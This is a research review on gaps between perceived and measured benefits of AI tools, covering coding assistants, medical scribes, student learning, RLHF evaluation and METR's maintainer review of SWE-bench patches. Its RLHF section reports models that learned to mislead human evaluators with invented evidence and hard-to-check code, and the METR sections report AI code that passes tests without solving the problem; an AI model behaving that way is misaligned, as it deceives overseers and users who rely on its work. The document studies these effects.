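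If the underestimate is real, it has at least two possible explanations, both untested. The Copilot users may not have known how long the job took by hand. Their guess implies 96 to 110 minutes, but the group without Copilot took 161. The job advertisement had listed the job as taking "around 1 hour" at most, so a Copilot user who took 71 minutes had little reason to think that others were taking nearly three hours. The recorded times also included any breaks, which participants might have left out when they thought about how long they took.

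People who had used Copilot for an hour or so gave the same average estimate as people who had only watched a one-minute video about it. The users may therefore have been reporting a general impression of the tool rather than anything they had noticed about their own speed. Using Copilot did seem to make people want it more. When asked for the highest monthly price at which they would still want to hear about its release, users averaged $27 and the others $17.

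Expectations can shape people's impressions even when there is no AI. *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026) reports an experiment in which people clicked back and forth between two targets, sometimes with what they believed was AI support. The support was fake and did not improve their performance. In interviews, participants still attributed differences in their performance to the supposed AI. None suspected a deception, though one wondered whether he was "just more practised".

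### Preferring Copilot without a clear saving

A smaller study from the same period found no clear saving. *Expectation vs. Experience* (Vaithilingam, Zhang and Glassman, 2022) tested 24 people, nearly all university students. Each did one short Python task with Copilot and a different one with an autocomplete tool that suggests one word or symbol at a time. The three tasks were deleting two columns from a data file, collecting the links on a web page and drawing a chart. Participants had 20 minutes for each task.

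| | With Copilot | With ordinary autocomplete |
|---|---|---|
| Average time of those who finished | 9 min 18 s | 10 min 23 s |
| Failed to finish | 5 of 24 | 2 of 24 |
| Rated helpfulness of the code (1 to 7) | 6.16 | 4.45 |

Neither the difference in time nor the difference in failures was statistically significant. Nineteen of the 24 participants preferred Copilot, and 23 found it more helpful. They liked having a starting point, even a wrong one, and not having to search online. Three of the five failures with Copilot happened because the participant could not debug its incorrect code in time.

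Vaithilingam and colleagues did not ask participants to estimate the time saved, though people sometimes cite the study as an early case of users overrating AI. Only seven participants mentioned that Copilot could save time, so at least 12 of the 19 who preferred it may have had other reasons. Only ten said they had more confidence in its code. The study was also so small that it could easily have missed a real saving.

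*Echoes of AI* (2025) describes another Copilot study with the same pattern, a trial with 51 participants. The automatic activity logs showed no significant effect, although 84% of respondents reported positive changes in their daily work. The estimated effects were mostly medium to large, so the most likely problem is again that the sample was too small. The workers may have noticed a benefit that the trial could not confirm.

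### The 2026 trial of an AI design tool

AI clearly saved time in a more recent trial outside programming. *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (Stewart, Anise and colleagues, 2026) tested Figma Make, which turns written instructions into working designs for apps and websites. The authors work for Figma, which sells the tool, but an outside research firm recruited the participants and ran the sessions. The participants were 50 professional designers and 50 product managers, who plan products and work with designers but usually do less design themselves. Half of each group could use the AI tool, and the other half edited a design by hand.

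Everyone attempted the same three changes to a social media app in the same order: converting a screen to dark mode, adding an item to a settings menu, and building a comment panel that slides up when someone clicks an icon. A moderator stopped the clock once the result matched a reference picture.

Among people who completed the tasks, those with AI took 20% less time when each task counted equally, and 27% less in total. They also rated the work 16% easier.

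| | Designers | Product managers |
|---|---|---|
| Dark mode | 1 min 21 s slower (not significant) | 3 min 13 s saved (not significant) |
| Settings menu | 1 min 10 s saved (not significant) | 4 min 34 s saved |
| Comment panel | 7 min 41 s saved | 15 min saved |
| All three tasks | 17% less time | 35% less time |
| Change in rated ease (1 to 7) | +0.07 (not significant) | +1.42 |

The designers' total saving is doubtful, because it was barely significant and another version of the analysis put it at only three minutes, which could easily be chance. Ratings of ease would have been a poor guide to the time saved on two of the tasks. The designers saved time on the comment panel, the hardest task, but did not rate it clearly easier with AI. The managers rated dark mode a full point easier with AI, although it did not clearly save them time.

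Stewart and colleagues did not ask participants how much time they thought the tool had saved, so we don't know whether the designers and managers overestimated the saving, underestimated it or judged it correctly.

### When a trial times only the people who finish

All three of these trials averaged completion times over only the people who finished, since the others had no completion time. This is harmless if AI doesn't affect who finishes, but in the design trial AI raised the managers' completion rate on the comment panel by 38 percentage points, from little more than a third to about three-quarters.

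If the managers who gave up were the slow ones, leaving them out makes working by hand look quicker than it was, so the design trial may understate how much AI helped the managers. Abandoned no-AI tasks could have the same effect in METR's second trial. The design trial could also overstate the saving if the extra people who finished were ones for whom AI did almost everything immediately, since their fast times would have no counterpart in the other group. Stewart and colleagues acknowledge the problem and advise reading the times alongside the completion rates.

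In Vaithilingam and colleagues' study, more people failed with Copilot, which probably made its average time look too short. If we count each failure as 20 minutes, the time limit, both averages come out between 11 and 12 minutes, and Copilot's one-minute advantage almost disappears. The problem is less serious in Peng and colleagues' study, because 78% of the Copilot group and 70% of the other group finished. A simple remedy is to report what share of each group had finished after, say, 20, 40 and 60 minutes, because this keeps everyone in the comparison.

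### Doctors who use AI to write their notes

Some of the best recent evidence comes from medicine, where record systems log how long doctors spend writing notes. An AI scribe records the doctor's conversation with the patient and drafts a note for the doctor to correct. *Subjective and Objective Impacts of Ambulatory AI Scribes* (2026) compares the logs of doctors at the University of California, San Francisco, with what they said about the time they spent.

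All 310 doctors had chosen to adopt the AI scribe. Their average documentation time fell 22%, from 22.2 to 17.3 minutes per scheduled clinic hour. Of the 252 who answered a survey, 86.5% said the scribe had reduced this time, which matches the direction of the average change.

Individual doctors' reports were much less reliable. The study found no clear association between the change in a doctor's logged time and the size of the reduction the doctor reported. Its model predicted that 31% of doctors whose time had not changed would say the scribe "significantly" reduced it. For doctors who saved 20 minutes per clinic hour, a very large saving, the predicted figure was only 42.5%.

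The doctors may still have judged the scribe correctly. A doctor's documentation time also changes with their patients, and the study had no comparison group. A doctor whose caseload became more complicated might truthfully say that the scribe saved time even though the log showed no saving. Such noise would weaken the association even if every doctor judged perfectly.

A before-and-after comparison can overstate the time AI saves, as a randomized trial at UCLA shows. UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* reports that doctors using a scribe called Nabla cut their average time per note by 41 seconds, from 4 minutes 30 seconds. Doctors without a scribe also got faster, by 18 seconds, which leaves a saving of 23 seconds from the scribe. A Nabla user who accurately timed their own notes before and after could have credited AI with nearly twice that saving.

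*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports the full trial, in which 238 doctors used Nabla, Microsoft's DAX Copilot or no scribe for two months. Compared with no scribe, Nabla reduced the time spent on notes by 9.5% and DAX by 1.7%, though the DAX reduction could be due to chance. But the doctors' ratings of how demanding their work was fell at least as much with DAX as with Nabla, and they judged the two tools' performance to be similar. The simplest explanation is that their relief had little to do with the time saved, although the confidence intervals for the two time savings overlap, so the tools may have been about equally fast.

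Doctors in a pilot at another medical group appear to have overestimated how much time they saved. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* found a logged saving of 13.6 minutes a day on writing notes, a little over an hour in a five-day week, while most users reported saving hours a week outside clinic time. The two figures cover different parts of the working day, and the logged one includes only heavy users, who presumably saved the most. The paper suggests that the doctors may have misjudged the time. That seems plausible, but the figures are not comparable enough to show by how much.

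### Familiarity, length and feedback

Only some of these studies asked users about time, and they asked in different ways.

| Work | Measured change in time | What users estimated | When they estimated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small web server (Peng and colleagues) | −56% | −26% or −35% | After the job |
| Tasks in familiar projects (METR, 2025) | +19% | −20% | After up to several weeks of work |
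| Everyday tasks (Yu and colleagues) | −8% | −56% | Before the tasks, mostly by other people |
| Medical notes (*Subjective and Objective Impacts of Ambulatory AI Scribes*) | −22%, with no comparison group | 86.5% said it had fallen | About three months after starting |

The two groups of programmers gave estimates no more than 15 percentage points apart, although the measured effects differed by 75. If programmers tend to guess that AI saves about a quarter of their time whatever the job, they will overrate it on work where it helps little and underrate it where it helps a lot. This tendency would also explain why Copilot users and people who had only seen a video gave the same answer. This explanation is a conjecture from two trials three years apart, with different tools and differently worded questions.

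Familiarity with the work seems to affect how much time AI saves. The managers in the design trial used Figma less than the designers and gained more from AI, and METR's programmers lost more time on tasks they knew well. Neither trial randomized familiarity, and designers and managers differ in other ways. It is unclear whether familiarity makes people better judges of the saving, since the estimates of METR's experts were far off and those of the freelancers apparently were too.

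AI can save very different amounts of time on tasks of similar length. In the design trial, the dark mode and settings menu tasks each took 10 or 11 minutes on average, but AI reduced the time by less than 5% on one and by 27% on the other. The saving may depend more on how much of the task AI can do from a short instruction than on the task's length. That would fit the large savings Yu and colleagues found on writing tasks, but neither team tested this directly.

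The freelancers could see immediately whether their code worked, but this apparently did not help them judge the saving, perhaps because they could not tell from a passed test how long the job would have taken by hand. The doctors had a much better basis for comparison because they had spent years writing notes without AI, yet their individual reports still matched the logs poorly. None of these studies gave some users better feedback than others, so we can't tell from them whether better feedback would improve users' estimates. A trial could test this by telling half of its participants how long other people took without AI, then asking everyone to estimate the saving on their next task.

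## People who rated AI-assisted work or learning as better than it was

People can misjudge the quality of AI-assisted work as well as its speed. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022), people with an AI assistant tended to write less secure code than people without one, but were more confident that their code was secure. To detect such mistakes, researchers need a measure of quality that doesn't depend on the user's own judgment, such as an answer key, a later test or expert grading.

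### Three errors, and the control that each needs

Suppose a student writes a lab report with AI. If she expects an A and the report deserves a C, she has overrated the report. If she thinks she could now write the next one alone, and she can't, she has overrated her own skill. If her teacher marks a false conclusion as correct, the teacher has approved someone else's wrong answer. These errors can occur separately. For example, a report might deserve an A even though the student learned nothing from it.

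People also overrate themselves when they work without AI, so a study that looks only at AI users can't show that AI caused the error. Let $q_A$ and $q_N$ be the average scores with and without AI, and let a hat mark what people believed their scores were. The perception gap can then be written in two ways:

$$(\hat{q}_A - \hat{q}_N) - (q_A - q_N) = (\hat{q}_A - q_A) - (\hat{q}_N - q_N).$$

The right-hand side is the overestimate with AI minus the overestimate without it. If people overrate their work by four points both with and without AI, their estimate of how much AI helped is still correct.

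### Programmers who thought insecure code was secure

Perry and colleagues analyzed the work of 47 people, two-thirds of them undergraduates. They randomly gave 33 of them an assistant that ran on Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, while the other 14 worked without it. The researchers let everyone search the web and stated in the instructions that the problems were about security. Two raters gave each program separate scores for whether it worked and whether it was safe. The researchers dropped a sixth task because its wording was too vague.

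| Task | Secure answers with AI | Secure answers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a message | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one permitted folder only | 12% | 29% |
| Add an entry to a database | 36% | 50% |
| Format a number in C | 21% | 14% |

People often accepted code once it worked, without checking it further. The assistant gave one participant a program that was missing a line. The participant worked out from the error message what to add, tested that the program ran, and submitted it with a security flaw still in it. On the database task, 36% of people with AI wrote code that would let an attacker insert their own commands, compared with 7% of people without it, which was only one person out of 14.

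The evidence that AI made the code less secure is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. When Perry and colleagues pooled the five tasks and adjusted for people's background, AI roughly halved the odds of a secure answer, but the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.056). When they analyzed each task separately in the same way, no effect of AI was significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons.

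After the tasks, participants rated how secure each of their five answers was. People with AI gave higher average ratings on all five. Both groups did the same tasks and answered the same questions, so ordinary overconfidence can't explain the difference unless the smaller group happened to contain unusually modest people. Among these studies, this is the clearest case of people with AI giving worse answers but rating them as more secure, although both differences come from a small sample.

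Some of the paper's more striking comparisons are based on very few people. Among participants with AI, those who wrote secure code trusted the assistant less than those who wrote insecure code. On the signing task, the average trust rating was 1.0 in the secure group and 3.53 in the insecure group, but only one person with AI wrote a secure answer. On the folder task, the averages were 1.5 and 4.0, and about four people with AI wrote a secure answer.

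The link between distrust and secure code is still plausible. Perry and colleagues found that 87% of secure answers differed substantially from anything the assistant had produced. People who already knew about security may have spotted the flaws, and so distrusted the code and changed it. If so, telling novices to be more suspicious might not help much, because they wouldn't know what to change.

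These results are for an early tool. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) cites a 2023 replication in which 27% of an assistant's suggestions were insecure, down from 37%. It also cites a separate experiment in which people writing C with AI introduced only 10% more security bugs than people without it. That fits the mixed result for C in the table. But the share of insecure suggestions doesn't show whether users have become better at noticing them.

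### Law-school problems: better scores and the same overestimate

AI improved people's work in the experiments reported in *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), later retitled *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*. Participants answered 20 multiple-choice logic problems from the admission test for American law schools. Those in the AI condition had a ChatGPT window beside each problem, running GPT-4o, and had to send it at least one message per problem. Afterwards, everyone estimated how many they had got right.

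The 246 participants in the first experiment all worked with AI. They scored 13.0 on average but guessed they had scored 16.5. Fernandes and colleagues compared them with 3,543 people who had answered the same problems without AI in an earlier study by other researchers and scored 9.5.

The second experiment had its own no-AI group and promised a bonus for accurate self-estimates. It included 245 people with AI and 207 without.

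| | With AI | Without AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual score out of 20 | 13.31 | 9.71 | 3.60 |
| Score people thought they got | 17.13 | 13.62 | 3.51 |
| Overestimate | 3.82 | 3.91 | −0.09 |

People overestimated their scores by almost four points whether or not they had AI. By the formula above, the perception gap is only about a tenth of a point. The title of Aalto University's press release about the research, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, is therefore stronger than these averages support.

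Comparing overestimates in points may understate the AI group's bias. Nobody can guess more than 20, so people who scored 13.3 had less room to overestimate than people who scored 9.7. The AI group's overestimate was 57% of the available room, and the other group's was 38%. Fernandes and colleagues fitted a statistical model that allows for this ceiling to the data from their first experiment and the earlier no-AI sample, and estimated that the bias was about twice as large with AI. Which comparison is better depends on its purpose. Someone deciding whether to use AI would care about the points gained, and people's estimates implied about the right number.

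A different question in the first experiment produced a larger gap, of 1.4 points. Participants with AI also estimated how many problems they would have solved without it, and said 11.6 on average. This means they believed AI had added 4.9 points, while the comparison with the earlier sample suggests it added about 3.5. Their estimates of their unaided scores seem fairly modest, since people in the second experiment who worked without AI thought they had scored 13.6.

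The AI users' main mistake may have been overestimating ChatGPT. When Fernandes and colleagues ran it alone on the 20 problems, it averaged 13.65, slightly better than the people using it. Participants guessed before they started that it would score 16.5 alone, and afterward they guessed 17.7, so working with it had, if anything, raised their opinion of it. The answers behind the 17.7 average varied so widely that some must have been above the maximum of 20, which may have inflated it.

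People had little sense of which of their answers were wrong. On a scale from 0 to 100, their confidence averaged 82 for correct answers and 77 for incorrect ones. When asked how they had used the chatbot, 59% described relying on it heavily, typically by copying in the problem and accepting the answer. Aalto University reports that most users rarely sent more than one prompt per problem. The 31 people who described ChatGPT as a partner, with phrases like "we did this", scored about the same as everyone else but thought they had got 18 out of 20.

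### Knowing about AI did not help

In their first experiment, Fernandes and colleagues gave participants a 31-item questionnaire on AI literacy, covering technical understanding, critical appraisal and practical use. People who scored higher on technical understanding overestimated their results more (a correlation of 0.21) and did not get more problems right. Scores on the other two parts had no clear relationship with the size of the overestimate, although people who scored high on any of the three were more confident in their answers.

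A correlation of 0.21 means that technical understanding accounts for only about 4% of the variation in people's errors. The questionnaire also asks people to rate their own abilities, so someone who generally thinks highly of themselves would claim both to understand AI and to have scored well on the logic problems, without either belief causing the other. Fernandes and colleagues could have tested this by giving the questionnaire to the no-AI group in the second experiment, but they did not. If self-declared AI experts had overrated their unaided work too, something about them other than their knowledge of AI would have to explain it.

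### Students who practised with a chatbot

A student can do well on practice problems with AI and still fail the exam. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025, reports a study of this problem. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the study was a randomized trial at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023, with nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms and four 90-minute mathematics sessions.

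Some students practised with an ordinary chatbot, some with a version that gave hints and withheld the answers, and some without either. They then took a test on the same material. KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* gives the main results:

| Practice with | Practice problems solved, compared with no AI | Test score, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% more | 17% lower |
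| Chatbot that gave hints | 127% more | About the same |

Students did much better in practice with either chatbot, so any who judged their learning by their practice results would have badly overestimated it. Those with the hint-giving version solved more than twice as many practice problems as students without AI, but did no better on the test. In an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024), Bastani and colleagues suggest that students with the ordinary chatbot had used it as a "crutch".

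Students who used AI, including high achievers, were too optimistic about their learning, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the business school where Hamsa Bastani works. It also reports that teachers tended to be too dismissive of AI's advantages. Students could be too optimistic without AI as well, but the trial had a no-AI group for comparison. Students with the ordinary chatbot who thought they had learned as much as that group were, on average, wrong.

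One possible cause is that people notice less difficulty when AI does the hard part. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) describes research suggesting that instant, fluent answers remove the signs of difficulty that normally make people stop and check, especially if they are new to a subject. For example, a student who pastes a problem into a chatbot instead of getting stuck on it doesn't find out until the test that they can't do it.

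### Programmers who knew they had learned less

Programmers in a later study seem to have judged their learning more accurately. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. None had used it. Anthropic, which supported the research, describes the participants as mostly junior engineers, although more than half had been coding for at least seven years. Half had a GPT-4o assistant that could write the complete solution if asked, and the other half had only instructions and web search. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

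The AI group scored about four points lower on the 27-point quiz and did not finish the tasks clearly faster. The score difference was largest on questions about finding errors in code, perhaps because people without AI had more practice at it. The typical person without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for those with AI.

Shen and Tamkin also had participants rate how much they had learned on a seven-point scale. Those without AI gave higher ratings, so the groups' beliefs differed in the same direction as their quiz scores. Some people in the AI group wrote that they had been "lazy" or still had many gaps in their understanding. But participants took the survey after the quiz. AI users who struggled with its 14 questions about Trio had just received feedback they normally lack, and they might have rated their learning higher before the quiz.

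The AI group may also not have fully noticed how they had done, since they rated the quiz about as difficult as the other group did but scored considerably worse. Participants rated their learning from 1 to 7, and no rating on that scale corresponds to a particular quiz score, so the study can show whether the groups' beliefs differed in the right direction but not whether either group was overconfident.

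*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) describes a larger experiment in which 704 participants predicted how many of six questions they would get right on a final test. Every group underestimated its score, by 0.93 questions among people who had worked without AI and by 0.53 among people who had simply used AI. Three other groups, which received feedback, rewards for effort or both, fell in between.

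So people don't always overrate what they know after using AI. The formula does produce a small positive gap here, because the AI users were less pessimistic than the people without AI:

$$(-0.53) - (-0.93) = +0.40 \text{ questions}.$$

People can underestimate their own score and still overrate AI's effect on it, but this example is too uncertain to rely on. The two groups differ by slightly more than chance would usually produce when compared on their own, but they are one of ten possible pairs, and the test across all five groups showed no clear difference.

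### Evaluators who approved wrong answers

The people in the studies so far judged their own work or learning. People also judge answers they did not help produce, and AI developers use these judgments to train models. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people rate a model's answers. Developers train a second model to predict those ratings, then adjust the first model so that its answers get higher predicted ratings.

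If raters sometimes approve wrong answers, this training can reward a model for wrong answers that look right. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether that happens. They trained small language models to answer questions about a long passage and to write short programs. Then they had people evaluate answers from before and after the training, without saying which were which.

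For the passages, 35 evaluators (mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students) had three minutes to decide which of two answers was correct. They saw the passage, the model's choice and its argument for that choice. For the programs, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether the code worked, and could run it and write their own tests. Participants earned more money for correct decisions.

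Wen and colleagues trained the passage model in two ways, once on ratings of arguments about such passages and once on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two answers. They had too few ratings of programs, so they rewarded code that passed the two simplest tests as a substitute for human approval. They used this substitute because evaluators in a pilot had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

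| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval (points) | Judgments that were wrong, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 | 43% → 59% | 41% → 65% |
| Passages, general preferences | 9.4 | 41% → 48% | 47% → 70% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31% → 46% | 30% → 48% |

The models' answers were barely more accurate after training. Evaluators approved more of them mainly because the evaluators had become worse at rejecting wrong ones. Those in the first row ended up doing worse than chance, since random guessing between two answers would be wrong half the time.

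Evaluators kept trying after the training. They used the full three minutes on passages, as they had before, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model. But the wrong answers had become harder to catch. The trained passage model produced more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so evaluators relied on testing it, and some incorrect programs passed every test they wrote. Experts who look beyond tests can reach a different conclusion, and the next section describes AI-written code that passes its tests but would still be rejected.

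Wen and colleagues also trained models by rewarding correct answers directly. Those models gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that rewarding approval caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning in general. A company therefore can't safely treat rising user ratings as proof that its model has improved. Ratings reflect perceived benefit, so training a model to raise them can widen the gap between perceived and measured benefit.

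The size of the effect probably depends on how much time the evaluators had. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words, which most people would need about 15 minutes to read. Evaluators had three minutes, so they had to rely on the model's argument. The models were also small and are now old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems.

The experiment could measure the effect of this training because evaluators judged answers from before and after it, but it had no human-written answers for comparison. Evaluators approved between 30% and 47% of the wrong answers produced even before the training, and they might have approved just as many from a confident human colleague.

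## AI-written code that passes its tests and would still be refused

A software project can judge a proposed change by running tests on it or by having a maintainer read it. METR compared the two methods in two studies, one in 2025 and one in 2026. In the larger study, it estimated that maintainers would refuse about half of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests.

### What the tests check and what a maintainer checks

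SWE-bench Verified, for years the best-known coding benchmark, consists of 500 real issues from 12 open-source projects. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, a model receives the issue description and the code before the fix, as a maintainer would have seen them. The model writes a change, and a program then runs two sets of tests. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. The second set already passes and should keep passing, which shows that the change hasn't broken anything the tests cover. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, a harder benchmark, uses the same two kinds of tests and counts an issue as resolved only if the change passes both.

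Tests like these are cheap to run thousands of times, and they give the same answer whoever runs them. But they only check behaviour that somebody thought to test, and maintainers care about more than behaviour. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, list what the maintainers of 36 open-source projects look for in a change:

- It solves the problem.
- It doesn't break anything else.
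- It passes the project's build, formatting and style checks.
- Any tests that come with it would really catch the bug.
- It leaves unrelated code alone.
- Other people on the project can read it, and it follows their conventions.

SWE-bench Verified covers the first two, to the extent that its tests check them. The other four mostly affect whoever works on the code later.

### Eighteen tasks reviewed by METR staff

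METR's *Research Update*, published in August 2025, describes a study of 18 issues from two projects in its developer trial. Fifteen came from the JavaScript library stdlib and three from the Python testing library Hypothesis. Programmers in the trial had taken an average of 1.3 hours to resolve each issue. METR chose issues for which the original programmer had written tests, then had an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt each one without seeing those tests.

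The agent passed all the tests in 38% of its attempts, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points. METR staff then read one attempt at each of 15 issues. They ran out of time for the other three. Four of the 15 attempts had passed the tests, but none was ready to merge. The staff recorded five kinds of failure.

| Problem | Attempts that failed the tests | Attempts that passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
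| Core function missing or wrong | 11 of 11 | 1 of 4 |
| Too few tests of its own | 10 of 11 | 4 of 4 |
| Missing or poor documentation | 8 of 9 | 3 of 4 |
| Formatting or typing errors | 8 of 11 | 3 of 4 |
| Other problems of code quality | 7 of 11 | 2 of 4 |

Every attempt had at least three of these problems. Problems outside the core function were about as common in attempts that passed the tests as in those that failed, so passing the tests did little to predict whether the rest of the work was acceptable.

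One task was to write a function that cuts text at a given position without splitting an emoji in half. The agent's version passed all the tests and did the same thing as the human-written version. But it was longer, included unnecessary error checks, and counted characters with new code when the project already had a function for that. It also lacked proper tests and documentation. METR estimated that somebody could fix all this in 15 minutes.

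In another task, the agent's function returned a list, which the human version did not. The tests didn't cover this and the instructions didn't mention it. The METR reviewer could not tell which behaviour the project would want, though a maintainer would probably have known.

METR estimated that a person would need an average of 42 minutes to make an attempt mergeable, or 26 minutes if it had passed the tests. Those 26 minutes are about a third of the time the programmers had needed to do the whole job. METR calls these estimates very rough. Its staff compared each attempt with the finished human version, so they may have underestimated how long it would take to find the faults without it.

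Code that nobody would merge as written could still be useful. If a job takes 78 minutes by hand and the agent's code needs 42 minutes of repairs, the agent saves time as long as instructing it and reading the code take less than 36 minutes.

The finding that none of the attempts was mergeable is less conclusive than it sounds, because only four had passed the tests. If maintainers accepted half of all such changes, they would still refuse four in a row one time in 16. METR's first chart of the result mistakenly showed a confidence interval of 0% to 0%, and METR replaced it. The projects were also large and unusually strict, and the agent was basic. METR excluded several attempts in which the agent had found the human solution on GitHub.

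### Four maintainers and 296 changes

In March 2026, METR published a larger study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*. This time the reviewers were four active maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified: two from scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. METR recruited them by cold email and paid them by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated their reviews highly.

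The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes by five models, covering 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues. METR's counts for the five models add up to 265 changes that had passed the automated grader. The other 31 had failed, and METR included them to check whether the grader was rejecting good code. The issues were simpler than those in the 2025 study. The original human fixes changed about 17 lines on average, compared with more than 500 in the earlier study.

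METR uploaded the changes to private copies of the projects on GitHub so that maintainers could review them much as they normally would. It told the maintainers that humans had written some of the changes, but not which ones. The maintainers could accept each change or ask for revisions, and they also rated how close it was to being mergeable.

On average, the automated grader scored the models 35 percentage points higher than the maintainers did. Correcting for maintainers who refuse good code reduced the gap to 24 points. The corrected gap was largest for pytest, at 43 points, compared with 23 for Sphinx and 18 for scikit-learn.

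METR also converted the results into *time horizons*. A model's time horizon is how long a human takes to do tasks that the model succeeds at half the time.

| Model | Changes that passed the grader, from 95 issues | Time horizon, automated grader | Time horizon, maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude 4 Opus | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
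| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

The individual figures are unstable because most issues in the benchmark take a similar amount of time and METR had to extrapolate, but the difference between the last two columns is large enough to hold despite this. METR adds that results like these make the slowdown in its 2025 trial slightly less surprising, even though leading models at the time could already resolve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified according to the automated grader.

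### Why maintainers refused the changes

Maintainers gave a main reason for each refusal. The least serious was poor code quality, such as a long-winded solution or one that ignored the project's standards. A more serious reason was that the change fixed the issue but broke something elsewhere. The most serious was that the change did not properly fix the issue, even though it had passed the tests written for that issue.

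The mix of reasons for refusal differed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more cases in which its code passed and still didn't solve the problem. Many of Claude 4 Opus's attempts passed tests that they would previously have failed, and fell short only on code quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet mainly improved that quality. GPT-5 passed about as many tests as the two newest Claude models, but its code quality was considerably worse, which a ranking by test results would not have shown.

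The reasons for a refusal matter to anyone using the code. A maintainer can get an unclear variable name fixed in a minute, but a bug that passes the tests may go unnoticed until a user runs into it.

### Correcting for maintainers who refuse good code

Maintainers don't always agree about what is good enough. To measure this, METR had the maintainers also review 47 randomly selected original human fixes, all of which the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them.

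A model whose changes were all as good as the human ones could therefore expect a score of about 68%. METR divides by this baseline:

$$\text{corrected score} = \frac{\text{share of changes accepted}}{0.68}.$$

If maintainers accept 34% of a model's changes, its corrected score is 50%. All the human fixes pass the automated grader, so its scores need no correction.

Readers can roughly reproduce the correction from METR's counts. The five models passed the grader on 265 of 475 attempts, or 56%. The uncorrected gap was 35 points, so maintainers accepted about 21%. Dividing by 0.68 raises this to 31% and narrows the gap to 25 points, close to the 24 that METR calculated from the full data.

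"About half" comes from the same figures. Maintainers accepted 21 of every 56 changes that passed the tests, or 37.5%. The correction raises the acceptance rate to 55%, so they would refuse about 45% for reasons other than noise.

The correction assumes that maintainers never accept a bad change by mistake. If they accepted 10% of the bad ones, the share $x$ of test-passing changes that were really good enough would satisfy

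$$0.68x + 0.10(1 - x) = 0.375,$$

which gives 47% instead of 55%.

A bigger problem is the small sample of 47 fixes. The true baseline could easily be anywhere from 55% to 80%, and METR leaves this uncertainty out of its error bars. At 55%, the average gap would be 18 points and maintainers would refuse about a third of the test-passing changes, while at 80% the gap would be 30 points and they would refuse slightly more than half. The automated grader clearly overstates how much of the code is mergeable, but the estimate of "about half" is imprecise.

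Maintainers rated 85% of all the human fixes, including most of those they refused, as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable, so they seem to have disagreed mainly over the last details. METR got similar results when it repeated its analysis with this easier standard, which suggests that the AI changes were not failing on details alone.

### Is the gap getting wider?

From the oldest model in the study to the newest, the corrected maintainer scores rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the grader's scores. METR considers this only weak evidence, so it doesn't establish that companies are training models to pass tests and neglecting everything else. The standard error is 5.5 points, so the difference isn't statistically significant at the usual 5% level. If the analysis includes only models that were the best available when they came out, the difference falls to 4.1 points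 a year, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, the gap between the two scores narrowed.

Even if maintainers always refuse the same share of test-passing changes, the gap in percentage points will widen as models pass more tests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed the tests on about 32% of issues and Claude 4.5 Sonnet on about 66%. With a constant refusal rate of 45%, the gap would have grown from 14 points to 30, or about 12 points a year, which is slightly more than METR observed. The widening is therefore compatible with newer models' test-passing code being as good as that of older models, or even a little better.

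### One attempt, no test tools and older models

The models had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor whose code is refused normally reads the comments, fixes the problems and tries again. METR does not claim that the models couldn't have satisfied the maintainers, and thinks that better instructions might solve many of the problems. The study also doesn't compare AI with humans on equal terms, because the human fixes had been through review before the projects merged them.

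The reviews also differed from ordinary ones. Because the code was old, the maintainers could not use the automatic tests and style checks that would normally run on each change. METR told them that the changes had passed an automated grader and asked them to overlook missing tests, both of which probably made them more lenient. They may have recognised some human fixes, or guessed from the style that other code came from AI. They also reviewed several solutions to the same issue, but METR found no sign that this made them stricter or more lenient.

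The newest model in the study was Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Several generations of models have since replaced it, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often a maintainer would refuse code from a current model.

### The benchmark's own faults

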